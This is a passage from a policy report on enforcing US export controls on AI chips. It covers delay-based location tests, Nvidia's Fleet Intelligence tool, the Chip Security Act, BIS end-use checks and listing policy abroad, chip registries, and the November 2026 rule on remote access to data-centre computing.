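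The leading method of location verification measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message. The delay shows how far the chip could be from the sender at most, but not its exact location.

### How the test works

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to that particular chip.
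4. The server calculates the greatest distance the message could have travelled in that time.

The calculation in the last step is:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most about 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 1,500 km. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. The 1,500 km limit holds for any connection, but the lower one holds only if the signal went through fibre all the way, since radio signals through the air are faster.

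The random number stops a smuggler from preparing the reply in advance, and the signature stops another computer from replying in the chip's place. A smuggler could use a computer in Johor to forward the message to a chip in Shenzhen, but that would only delay the reply.

Signing also takes time. If a chip needs 20 milliseconds to sign, that delay would add 3,000 km to the limit. The server can subtract the usual signing time, but this is safe only if nobody can make the chip sign faster than usual.

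Busy networks cause delays too, so the server should send several messages and use the fastest reply. If four replies take 14, 3, 27 and 9 milliseconds, the 3-millisecond reply shows that the chip is within 450 km, and the slower replies don't weaken that result.

### How precise is it?

BIS mostly needs to know whether a chip is in China, and how hard that is to rule out depends on where the server is. These rough figures use the speed of light and the distance to Hainan or the nearest part of mainland China:

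| Server in | Distance to China | Slowest reply that rules out China |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2,000 km | 13 milliseconds |
| Bangkok | 830 km | 5.5 milliseconds |
| Hanoi | 130 km | 0.9 milliseconds |

A chip in Johor should easily meet the Singapore limit. A chip in Hanoi might fail its limit even if it were next to the server, because signing could take longer than 0.9 milliseconds.

The method can locate a chip to within tens to hundreds of miles, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate of about 20 miles (32 km) at best from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. That is still too coarse to show whether a chip is in Singapore or across the border in Johor, Malaysia. Nobody seems to have published a field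 test on a large number of AI chips, so both figures are best treated as estimates.

### What a reply leaves open

A valid reply proves that a device with the chip's secret key was within a certain distance of the server at that moment. It doesn't show which building the chip is in, who owns it, or who is using it over the internet. If the Johor data centre sold its 64 servers to a company across the street without the required licence, the chips would still give valid replies.

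A missing reply is harder to interpret. The chip may be in China, but it may also be switched off, in a crate, under repair or on a network that the owner keeps off the internet for security. Rebuilding.tech argues that a missing reply is still useful because it means the chip is no longer confirmed to be in an allowed place, so BIS can concentrate on the chips that don't reply.

In the New York case, the dummy servers could not have replied. The real ones in China could only have replied too slowly or not at all. But Company-1 could have explained the missing replies by saying its servers were in storage. BIS would therefore need to limit how long chips can stay in storage before someone inspects them.

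The most dangerous failure is a false reply. Someone who extracts a chip's secret key could install it in a small computer in Johor, which would then reply while the chip works in Shenzhen. Rebuilding.tech considers this very difficult on a large scale, because smugglers might have to extract a separate key from each of thousands of GPUs. CNAS is more cautious, warning that commercial chip security features are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware in hand, and need to be much stronger. A smuggler with one order of 512 chips would probably leave them offline. But if a government found a cheap way to extract the keys from a popular model, BIS could receive reassuring replies for thousands of chips that had been moved.

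### How it compares with video and screening

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares methods that BIS or companies could introduce within about a year. The last column shows how they would apply to the Johor example.

| Method | Advantage | Weakness | Result in Johor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based test | Cheap, and almost immediate | Tells little about chips in transit or in a warehouse | 512 chips silent or too far away |
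| Video inspection | Cheaper than a visit | The company can stage it, or fake the video with AI | The managers film the older servers |
| On-site inspection | Effective | Takes a lot of work and money | Depends on what the officer tests |
| Customer screening | Can reveal hidden owners before a sale | Cannot monitor the chips afterwards | Nothing wrong, since the company is real |

Avellar recommends on-site inspections for high-risk exports rather than routinely. BIS, the exporter or an independent auditor could carry out any of these checks, but BIS has no system for accrediting auditors. Such a system could help because BIS has few staff, although the alleged "friendly" auditor in New York shows why BIS would have to supervise it.

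Another weakness of video is that the company operates the camera, as the recordings Sun allegedly supplied in New York illustrate. An inspector could make a live video call harder to fake by asking the company to start a randomly chosen server and display its chips' identifiers. But once that server is running, a remote test can read the identifiers anyway and provide stronger proof.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

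Nvidia already has software that can do part of a remote check, called Fleet Intelligence. The company introduced it in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports. The owner installs a small open-source program on its servers. The program collects GPU data without changing anything on the GPUs and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The service also uses communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

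On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing capacity) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds can use the tool to show BIS the identity and location of their GPUs during an inspection. None of the published descriptions mentions a continuous feed to BIS, so Nvidia may know that a chip has stopped reporting long before BIS does.

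Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Even if all were abroad, they would be about 3 percent of the roughly 3 million controlled chips estimated to be outside the United States and China. The new requirement should raise the share, but Nvidia has not announced a start date, penalties for refusing, or an exact method for verifying location during audits.

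Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs are the only ones the tool can cryptographically confirm as genuine. The tool also works with the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but without this proof, so BIS would have to place more trust in the owner's computer.

The requirement also misses some of the buyers that matter most, such as trading companies that resell servers and shell companies with no data centre, because they are not neoclouds. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery, which could help with these buyers if it chooses its targets well.

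Nvidia would be checking its own customers, some of them very large. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Megaspeed was a major customer even while it was under suspicion. This is a good reason for BIS to receive at least a list of silent chips directly, without waiting for Nvidia to decide that a customer looks suspicious.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

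Representative Bill Huizenga and seven cosponsors from both parties introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in 2025. A machine-generated summary in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* describes the original bill as requiring location verification before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

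Huizenga offered the bill as an addition to the annual defence bill in June. That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), no longer makes a remote test compulsory. It would require exported data-centre chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them to a country of concern. Several kinds of mechanism would qualify:

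- periodic on-site audits or inventories
- periodic statements by an American-owned company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for
- delay-based tests using a trusted server
- other methods, or a combination, that give Commerce significant confidence

An American-owned company would have to certify that it keeps secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. Its deadlines would run from the day the bill becomes law:

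| Deadline | What Commerce must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Start assessing possible mechanisms and their costs |
| 210 days | Report its plans to Congress |
| 270 days | Publish proposed regulations |
| One year | Issue a final rule and require a mechanism for exported chips |
| Two years, then annually for three years | Assess and report on possible improvements |

The final rule could require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still in an allowed place, or when there is evidence of tampering. Companies would have a reasonable time to repair a faulty mechanism before reporting it.

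The June text also keeps the original bill's provision allowing Commerce to maintain a record of exported chips. Commerce could demand the information it needs from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or exporting the chips. These powers would give a chip registry a much firmer legal basis, but the text doesn't require Commerce to create one.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, had agreed to include it in the final defence bill. Her sources said the bill had changed little, but Congress still had to pass the whole package. If it becomes law at the end of December, companies may not have to comply until the end of 2027. Commerce could also, after giving Congress 30 days'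 notice, waive the requirements to protect American competitiveness and security.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the committee's version makes inspections optional and "periodic", so companies could prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the criticism is sound, and the June text has the same wording. Commerce could fix the problem in its regulations by choosing inspection dates and chips at random.

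Commerce could also meet the bill's central requirement without detecting every illegal sale. The required mechanism only has to cover diversion to countries under a US arms embargo and any others that Commerce names. An unlicensed sale between two Malaysian companies would not count unless Commerce named Malaysia.

### Is it feasible, and is it a backdoor?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. But Nvidia's decision to require its own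 tool makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. The objection that tracking is untested is stronger, at least until someone publishes test results that include attempts to cheat.

The cost seems manageable. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) found that the bill would cost private companies less than the legal threshold for a costly mandate, roughly $200 million a year.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, also raised a security objection in August 2025, arguing that kill switches (which let someone disable a chip remotely) and backdoors (which give someone hidden access to it) would help hackers and hostile governments. He contrasted these with optional software that the user controls. Fleet Intelligence fits that description less well now that Nvidia intends to make it compulsory for some customers, although they can still inspect its source code.

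Security researchers who worry about backdoors can point to the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency designed in the 1990s to encrypt communications while letting government officials read private data. CNAS cites Clipper as an example of bad design and argues that a location test needs no such access. A chip's reply to a delay-based test contains a signature and reveals roughly where the chip is, but not what work it is doing.

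That answers the privacy objection to the test itself, but not to all the software that might come with it. Fleet Intelligence sends Nvidia more than a signed number, and a cloud company may reasonably not want its supplier to have that data. A separate program that only answers location tests would be easier to accept. The June text tells Commerce to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it considers later improvements.

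The Chinese government has also raised the backdoor objection. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A delay-based test cannot switch off a chip, and the June text expressly does not direct Commerce to require physical changes for location checks, a kill switch, or a feature that restricts where a chip works.

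China still has some reason to worry about what might come next. That clause doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring a kill switch under its other powers, and CNAS and rebuilding.tech also discuss chips that would slow down or stop working without a valid licence. These features would be different from a location test, but that may do little to reassure a government that expects to be a target. China's objection is weaker for chips in Malaysia, where the buyer can decide whether to accept the test as a condition of getting the chips.

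### From a silent chip to a visit

Avellar suggests using delay-based tests to find anomalies and following them up with video or on-site inspections. With a registry, this could work well in the Johor example. The registry lists 2,112 chips at the site. Each week, 1,600 of them reply quickly enough to show that they are near Singapore, and the registry records the date. The other 512 don't reply. BIS asks the owner why, and the owner says they are in storage. An officer then goes to see those 512 chips, bringing a list of their identifiers.

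This could make visits much more productive. Suppose that 10,000 of 3 million chips are in China and never reply, and that 1 percent of the others are silent for honest reasons. About 40,000 chips would then be silent, and a quarter of them would be diverted. Using the same formula as before:

| How BIS chooses chips | Share diverted | Inspections for a 90 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
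| At random from all chips | 0.3% | 690 |
| At random from silent chips, 1% honest silence | 25% | 8 |
| At random from silent chips, 5% honest silence | 6% | 36 |

The 1 and 5 percent figures are invented, and BIS would need a trial to find the real ones. But even if chips fairly often fail to respond for innocent reasons, the remote test saves a lot of work. BIS could save more by comparing whole sites, since a data centre where 24 percent of the chips don't respond deserves a visit before one where 1 percent don't.

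Smugglers would try to explain away missing replies by reporting chips as stored, broken or destroyed, so BIS would have to inspect some of those chips. It should also visit a random sample of chips that do reply, to find out whether someone has copied their keys.

Owners would still need a reason to accept the test. Rebuilding.tech proposed rewarding them through an exception in the AI Diffusion Rule that let companies in many countries each receive up to about 1,700 H100-equivalent chips a year without a licence. Under the proposal, BIS would have cut the limit to 200 in riskier countries but kept it at 1,700 for chips with approved security features. That rule is gone, but BIS could attach a similar condition to any exemption it offers Malaysian companies that register their chips. The chips would have to respond to regular location tests, and the company would have to agree to a visit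 whenever they stopped responding.

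## What happens when a visit is refused abroad?

If 512 chips at the Johor data centre stop replying to location tests, BIS can send an officer to look for them. But the managers may refuse to open the server room, or the Malaysian government may never agree to a date. The officer can't inspect the chips without their consent, because BIS has no power of search in another country.

### Why BIS cannot insist

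A country may apply its laws to some conduct abroad, but it may not send officials to enforce them on another country's territory without that country's permission. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this principle in 1927 in the *Lotus* case. The United States, for example, requires a Malaysian company to get a licence before reselling a controlled chip. A US officer who forced entry to the company's premises in Malaysia would be breaking Malaysian law.

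American investigators can ask the local police for help. But police generally need to suspect an offence under their own law before they can search a building, and refusing to meet a foreign official is unlikely to be an offence.

BIS therefore relies on its control over future supply. In a speech published in USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004), Kenneth Juster, who then ran BIS, said countries could expect more flexible licensing if they gave American officials the access they needed, but not if they made access very difficult.

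The threat of losing American supply deters a company more the longer it expects to keep buying. Suppose a data centre could make $5 million by selling 512 chips to China, and earns $2 million a year from hardware that only American suppliers offer. If its owners plan to run it for another five years, losing that supply would cost them $10 million, twice what they would make from the sale. If they plan to close it next year, they can sell the chips, refuse the visit and still profit.

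### Two periods of 60 days

A company may be perfectly willing to receive an officer when its government is not. Before October 2022, BIS could put such a company on the Unverified List, but it had no timetable for going further. On 7 October 2022, Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's head of export enforcement, issued a memorandum that set one. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* sets out the steps:

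1. BIS asks for an end-use check.
2. If the host government has prevented the check for 60 days, BIS moves to add the company to the Unverified List.
3. If the government prevents it for another 60 days after the listing, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List.

If BIS asked on 4 January 2027 to check a company and the company's government kept refusing, BIS could put the company on the Unverified List on 5 March and propose it for the Entity List on 4 May. The proposal might still fail, because a committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides by majority vote. According to BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), the committee can remove a company from the Entity List only by unanimous vote, so an honest company listed because of its government's refusal may be harder to remove than it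 was to add.

BIS changed the EAR on the same day so that it could list companies for circumstances outside their control. The change is hard on honest companies, but without it a government could protect a smuggler by never answering BIS's letters. Akin Gump makes a better complaint, that BIS did not say which companies were on the Unverified List because of their governments. A listed company might not know that it had 60 days to get its government to act.

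Four months is also long enough to buy a large number of chips. The company in the New York case allegedly bought at least $510 million worth of servers in a few weeks. During the first 60 days, a company whose government is stalling the visit is not on any public list, so sellers have no warning.

Akin Gump describes a faster option, dating from September 2022, in which BIS tells particular exporters that they need a licence to supply a particular company. BIS can give this notice by telephone if it confirms it in writing within two working days. It needs specific facts that point to a significant risk, and a blocked visit to a site with hundreds of silent chips could reasonably meet that test. BIS would need to notify only a few chip designers and large server builders.

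### How BIS has used the policy

BIS took these actions in the first year:

| Date | Chinese parties | Parties elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Added 31 to the Unverified List and removed nine | None |
| 16 December 2022 | Removed 26 after successful checks | Removed one in Pakistan and moved nine in Russia to the Entity List |
| 22 August 2023 | Removed 27 after successful checks | Removed six in five other countries after successful checks |

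The December figures come from BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022), and the August figures from BIS's *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023).

The 31 Chinese parties included Yangtze Memory Technologies, a large maker of memory chips, and several universities. Yangtze was added to the Entity List that December, but BIS's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022) says the reason was unrelated to a blocked check. The nine Russian parties were the only ones in that first round that BIS moved to the Entity List because their government had prevented a visit.

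BIS regards the policy as a success in China. Axelrod told a House subcommittee that the Chinese government had allowed no checks in the two years before the policy, and that BIS had completed more than 130 in the year after (*Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod*, 2023).

The first half of that claim may be too strong. On the day the policy began, BIS removed nine Chinese parties from its list because it had verified them. It had added seven of them only in February 2022. BIS may have verified them without a normal visit, or it may have managed a few checks that Axelrod did not count. Its August 2023 announcement mentions only "lengthy scheduling delays". Either way, 130 checks in a year was a big improvement.

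The end of China's pandemic restrictions is another possible explanation. *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (The Star, 2024) reports that Axelrod acknowledged in 2024 that lockdowns had made visits difficult, but credited the threat of listing. The timing supports him. *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (Export Compliance Daily, 2022) reports that Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, had noticed a "change in attitude" at China's commerce ministry by early December 2022. BIS had cleared the 26 Chinese parties by the middle of that month, and China began lifting most of its restrictions only on 7 December. The reopening probably made many of the 2023 checks easier, but it came too late to explain the first ones.

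The same threat failed in Russia because the United States had already cut off most useful exports after the invasion of Ukraine, so the Russian government had little to gain by letting inspectors in. This policy gives BIS leverage only over a government that still wants US exports.

### China's terms for a visit

Chinese officials had frustrated American inspection teams for years before the two commerce ministries reached an understanding in April 2004. *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004), an American summary of that month's trade talks, describes agreed procedures for end-use visits and a way to discuss problems. BIS (2006) called the understanding an exchange of letters. In October 2004, Juster reported that teams were visiting on the agreed schedule without "any resistance" and had found no diversion.

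The understanding allowed American officers to carry out checks in China, but left them dependent on the Chinese commerce ministry. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, said the ministry routinely constrained checks and sometimes allowed only half a day for one, according to Export Compliance Daily (2022). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export control reforms sought by key lawmaker* summarises a later proposal that Commerce renegotiate the agreement because it limits BIS's ability to conduct checks on its own terms and schedule.

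Half a day might be enough to read the identifiers of a few dozen chips if the servers are running and the officer has a list, but not if the managers spend the morning explaining invoices. The 60-day policy makes this problem worse because the ministry can end the 60-day count by allowing a poor check. For controlled chips, BIS should treat a check as complete only if the officer chose which servers to test and was able to test them.

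Access seems to have continued after 2023. BIS approved far more post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024 than in 2022, and the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General blamed the missed ones on poor supervision at BIS, not on Chinese obstruction. But the Inspector General's figures combine the mainland with Hong Kong and do not show how long officers spent at each site. They also stop in September 2024, so they do not show whether the ministry has become less helpful since.

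BIS also gained leverage over Chinese AI companies from the January 2026 policy, which gave them something to lose by failing a check. Before that, they had little to lose because the United States refused nearly all sales of advanced AI chips to China. BIS's leverage will weaken again if the Chinese government decides it would rather have these companies buy Chinese chips.

### Hong Kong, Singapore, Malaysia and the UAE

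The EAR treat **Hong Kong** as part of China, although BIS has posted an officer there since 2004. Hong Kong has its own licensing system for strategic goods, and its government enforces United Nations sanctions but not those of individual countries. A company that sends servers to Shenzhen in breach of American rules has therefore not necessarily broken local law. An officer who finds an empty office can report it to BIS, but the Hong Kong police may have no offence to investigate.

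**Singapore** has used its own criminal law. In February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the servers. The case does not depend on American export rules, because lying to a supplier to obtain goods is a crime in Singapore. Although an end-user statement is weak evidence of where servers are, a false one can give local police a reason to search. The police may still need the supplier's records, and Singapore's complaint about Supermicro suggests that getting them can be slow.

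In July 2025, **Malaysia** began to require a permit and 30 days' notice for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance American AI chips. Smugglers who mislabel servers, for example as tea, won't apply for a permit, but Malaysian customs officers can act against their shipments under Malaysian law. The permit requirement does not help officers find out whether chips declared to be in Johor are still there.

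In the **United Arab Emirates**, access depends more on an understanding between governments. The UAE had 31 companies and laboratories on the Unverified List in September 2024, second only to China and Hong Kong, according to The Star. The two governments have since become much closer on AI. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) reports that the UAE accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects. This gives the UAE good reason to make sure American officers get into its data centres, but it also gives the American government a reason not to let one bad inspection end the deal.

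BIS has begun to pressure host governments directly. According to Legal 500, it weighs their cooperation when it reviews licences under the November 2026 rule, and it may respond to a country that tolerates evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a less favourable country group. These threats are more serious than listing one company, but carrying them out would also hurt honest buyers in the country. BIS is unlikely to do so over a single missed visit.

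### Getting consent before delivery

Getting a company to agree to inspections is much easier while it is still waiting for its chips. But an earlier American programme for trusted Chinese companies shows why the company's consent may not be enough.

Companies in that programme, called validated end users, could receive certain goods without individual licences if they agreed to let American officials review their records and visit their sites. eWeek's *GAO Seeks Suspension of High-Tech Export Program* reports that the Government Accountability Office found Commerce had not reached an agreement with China on how to conduct these visits. Commerce replied that it could use the classified 2004 understanding. The Chinese government therefore still controlled whether officials could visit, even though the companies had consented.

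The data-centre version of the programme, which BIS created in 2024, also required operators to accept on-site reviews. Since that version was abolished in November 2026, BIS has had to obtain consent through individual licences or the terms of exemptions.

BIS considered a broader system in early 2026. Press reports in March described a draft rule that would have sorted buyers by the number of chips they wanted. The Fudan article gives these thresholds, measured in Nvidia GB300 chips or their equivalent:

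| Size of purchase or project | Reported requirements |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 chips | A lighter procedure, probably a licence exception with conditions |
| More than 1,000 | Government approval before the buyer could seek a licence |
| More than 200,000 for one company | Security assurances from the host government, and investment in American AI |

The government withdrew the draft on 13 March. The top tier would have required the host government's commitment in advance, which the older Chinese programme lacked. But few projects need the 200,000 chips that would have put them in that tier. The Johor order, for 512 chips, would have fallen into the lightest tier, and smugglers could have split larger orders to stay in that tier.

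A useful consent condition would set a deadline for admitting officers and let them test running chips of their choice. It should also require the buyer to put the same right of access into its customers' contracts, so that a manager can't keep a room locked by saying it belongs to somebody else. Where the government has to approve visits, BIS could ask it for a general letter of permission before issuing the first licence, so that BIS learns of any refusal before the chips arrive.

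### The January 2026 terms for China

The policy for licensed sales to China relies mostly on the laboratory test before shipment and the recipient's vetting of its own customers, neither of which requires a visit. It applies to chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to the Fudan article. The buyer may not use them for military purposes.

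A laboratory in California can confirm that a chip is no more powerful than the licence allows, but it cannot find out where the chip is six months later. Customer vetting could help with that, but the recipient does the vetting, and BIS would normally need the Chinese commerce ministry's help to check on site whether it was done properly.

According to the Fudan article, Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argued that BIS struggles to verify where chips go and how buyers use them once they reach a competitor. He also worried that the sales would add substantially to China's computing capacity. Better inspections could address only the first objection, because China would gain computing capacity even if every chip stayed with its declared civilian buyer.

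The volume limit is easier to enforce than the ban on military use, because BIS can count shipments before they leave. For an inspector, the limit is probably the policy's best feature, since it reduces the damage a false promise can do even if nobody ever gets into the data centre.

### Commercial secrets and sovereignty

The Fudan scholars make two main objections to American inspections abroad, and they have Europe and Southeast Asia in mind as well as China.

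The scholars first object that disclosure goes only one way. They expected that the draft rule would have required companies to tell the US government what a data centre was for, how it made money, who rented its computers and how its AI models were built. A cloud company would have had to share this information to get its chips, and might have lost its customers' trust by doing so. The scholars give the example of Nscale, a British company planning to supply Microsoft with computing from 200,000 GB300 chips. All of Nscale's European sites would have come under American scrutiny.

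Their second objection concerns sovereignty. The scholars argue that if American officials can enter a data centre, inspect the servers and read its operating logs, the United States increasingly controls a building that the host country owns. They compare such a site to an American "enclave". This would be especially bad for a country that built the data centre to depend less on foreign technology.

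American officials reply that nobody has to buy the chips. Juster argued in 2004 that oversight makes trade in sensitive goods possible, since the United States could not otherwise risk exporting them. BIS adds that companies benefit from a successful check, as the removals from the Unverified List showed.

The reply is fairly convincing for a short visit to confirm that chips are where the buyer promised to keep them, because reading a chip's identifier does not reveal what the chip is computing or for whom. The reply is much less convincing for inspections of model designs and customer lists, because a company with no comparable supplier has little choice. BIS would probably get more cooperation if it kept location checks separate from these broader inspections and asked for the broader ones only when it had a specific reason.

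China's government has not treated every visit as a violation of its sovereignty. According to Global Times, the foreign ministry welcomed the August 2023 removals as a sign that the two countries could resolve specific concerns through communication based on "mutual respect". The commerce ministry said that the removals helped normal trade. Both governments seem able to accept inspections that China helps arrange, though BIS has the least control over those inspections.

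### Who else could inspect?

If an American officer can't get in, somebody else might. The three obvious candidates have different weaknesses:

| Inspector | What helps them get in | Why they might pass a bad site |
|---|---|---|
| The exporter | A contract, and the buyer's need for repairs and more chips | An honest report could cost the exporter a large customer |
| An independent auditor | A contract, without the presence of a foreign official | The company under inspection may choose and pay the auditor |
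| The host government | Local powers of entry and search | It may want to protect investment or a well-connected company |

Exporters know their products best and can stop supplying a buyer immediately. But the New York and Taiwanese cases both involve employees who allegedly helped deceive their own companies' reviewers. An exporter's audit is a useful first check, but BIS should be wary of treating it as sufficient.

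Independent auditors would be more reliable if BIS assigned them and paid them from a common fund, so that auditors would not lose business by being strict. This could work well in Malaysia or Singapore. It would be riskier in China, where the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American due-diligence company, in March 2023 and detained five of its local employees. A private auditor in China would need the government's permission almost as much as a BIS officer does.

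Inspectors from the host government would largely answer the sovereignty objection, and they can return without arranging a trip from another country. BIS could check their honesty by repeating a few of their inspections at random. Suppose Malaysian inspectors visited 200 sites and wrongly passed 20 of them. If BIS repeated 20 of the visits, it would have about an 89 percent chance of reaching at least one wrongly passed site. BIS would have to arrive soon after the first inspection, before the owner could bring in other chips, and both inspections would have to record the chips' identifiers.

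Joint visits may be easier to arrange than repeat visits. The Malaysian official would have the legal right to enter, and the American officer could bring the list of chips and choose which ones to test. But neither kind of visit helps if the host government wants the chips to disappear.

### What a registry can do without a visit

If a company refuses a visit, a registry cannot confirm that the chips are on site. The refusal doesn't prove diversion, since the company may be protecting a customer's secrets or waiting for a ministry to reply. But BIS can use the registry to work out how many chips it has been unable to check and how much that matters.

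Suppose BIS selects 690 chips at random from the 3 million on the list. Officers check 600 and find four missing, but owners or governments refuse access to the other 90. If all 90 are in place, four of the 690 are missing, or 0.6 percent, and if all 90 are gone, 94 are missing, or 13.6 percent. At those rates, between about 17,000 and 409,000 of the 3 million chips would be missing, before allowing for sampling error. BIS could narrow that range far more by gaining access to the refused sites than by doubling the sample in countries that already cooperate.

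Remote tests could help. If 80 of the 90 chips sent back valid replies that placed them close enough to their declared sites, and nobody had copied their keys, the worst case would fall to 14 missing out of 690, or about 61,000 chips overall. BIS could then focus its pressure on the owners of the other ten.

The registry would also let BIS target its threat to cut off future supply more precisely. BIS could see every other site owned by the same parent company and stop new deliveries to all of them until someone had inspected the selected chips. This would cover a new subsidiary with a different name if it had to declare its parent honestly. BIS could also limit how many uninspected chips a company may hold, so that a company that had bought 5,000 would have to let someone count them before it could buy 5,000 more.

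None of this would recover chips that have already left, or affect a shell company that has finished its business. BIS has to rely on checking such a company before the sale, while the company still needs a licence.

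## Can a check show who uses the chips?

Even if the Johor data centre does everything BIS could ask of it, a company in Shanghai could be renting 1,500 of its 2,112 chips over the internet. This could happen while all the chips are in their declared racks and respond to every location test in time, the registry is correct, and the managers let the officer open any server.

The customer opens an account, uploads its data and programs, and uses however many chips the operator's software assigns to it. No hardware crosses a border, so customs officers have nothing to stop and BIS has no missing chips to find. For the Shanghai company, renting is nearly as good as smuggling, and it doesn't have to repair the chips. The main drawback is that the operator can cut off its access. For the United States, this makes renting less dangerous than smuggling, because a forbidden rental can end as soon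 as somebody discovers it.

Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) opens with this situation, in which a chip "never moves" while a customer in a restricted country logs in. BIS is trying to control such remote access with its November 2026 rule.

### The limit of 12 million

The rule added section 744.24 to the EAR, which now requires a licence to supply controlled chips to some foreign data centres. A seller needs one if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking who uses the computing power. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

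The unit is total processing performance (TPP), which BIS calculates from the manufacturer's figures for a chip:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication and one addition, which is why the formula counts it twice. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989.5 trillion a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. "Aggregate TPP" is the sum for all the chips in a group. National Law Review converts the limit into hardware:

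| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The limit applies to capacity, not total computing. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the limit, while one that rents 3,000 for a week appears to exceed it, even though the first company gets about twelve times as much computing. An officer therefore needs to know the largest number of chips that Chinese customers could use at once, which a yearly bill may not show.

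It is also unclear whether the limit applies to Chinese customers separately or together. Most law firms describe it as covering access for "companies". On that reading, two unrelated customers with 400 H100s each would together exceed it. But Katten describes it as applying to a single company, and advises data centres to track computing by customer group.

The section does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company could rent 5,000 H100s in Texas without triggering it.

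### Linked sites and indirect customers

An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between buildings, because the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link between the facilities is enough for them to count as linked. If one operator runs such a network and gives a Chinese customer 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Singapore, their total computing power is about 12.7 million.

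If the customer rents 400 chips from each of two unrelated operators, the sites are probably not linked, and each operator sees only its own half of the rental. BIS would have to compare both customer lists to notice that the same customer is on each.

The rule also covers computing supplied through an intermediary. According to Holland & Knight, this includes a customer from an unrestricted country that trains AI models for a Chinese company or provides models to it. A Singaporean start-up with Singaporean owners could therefore push a data centre over the limit.

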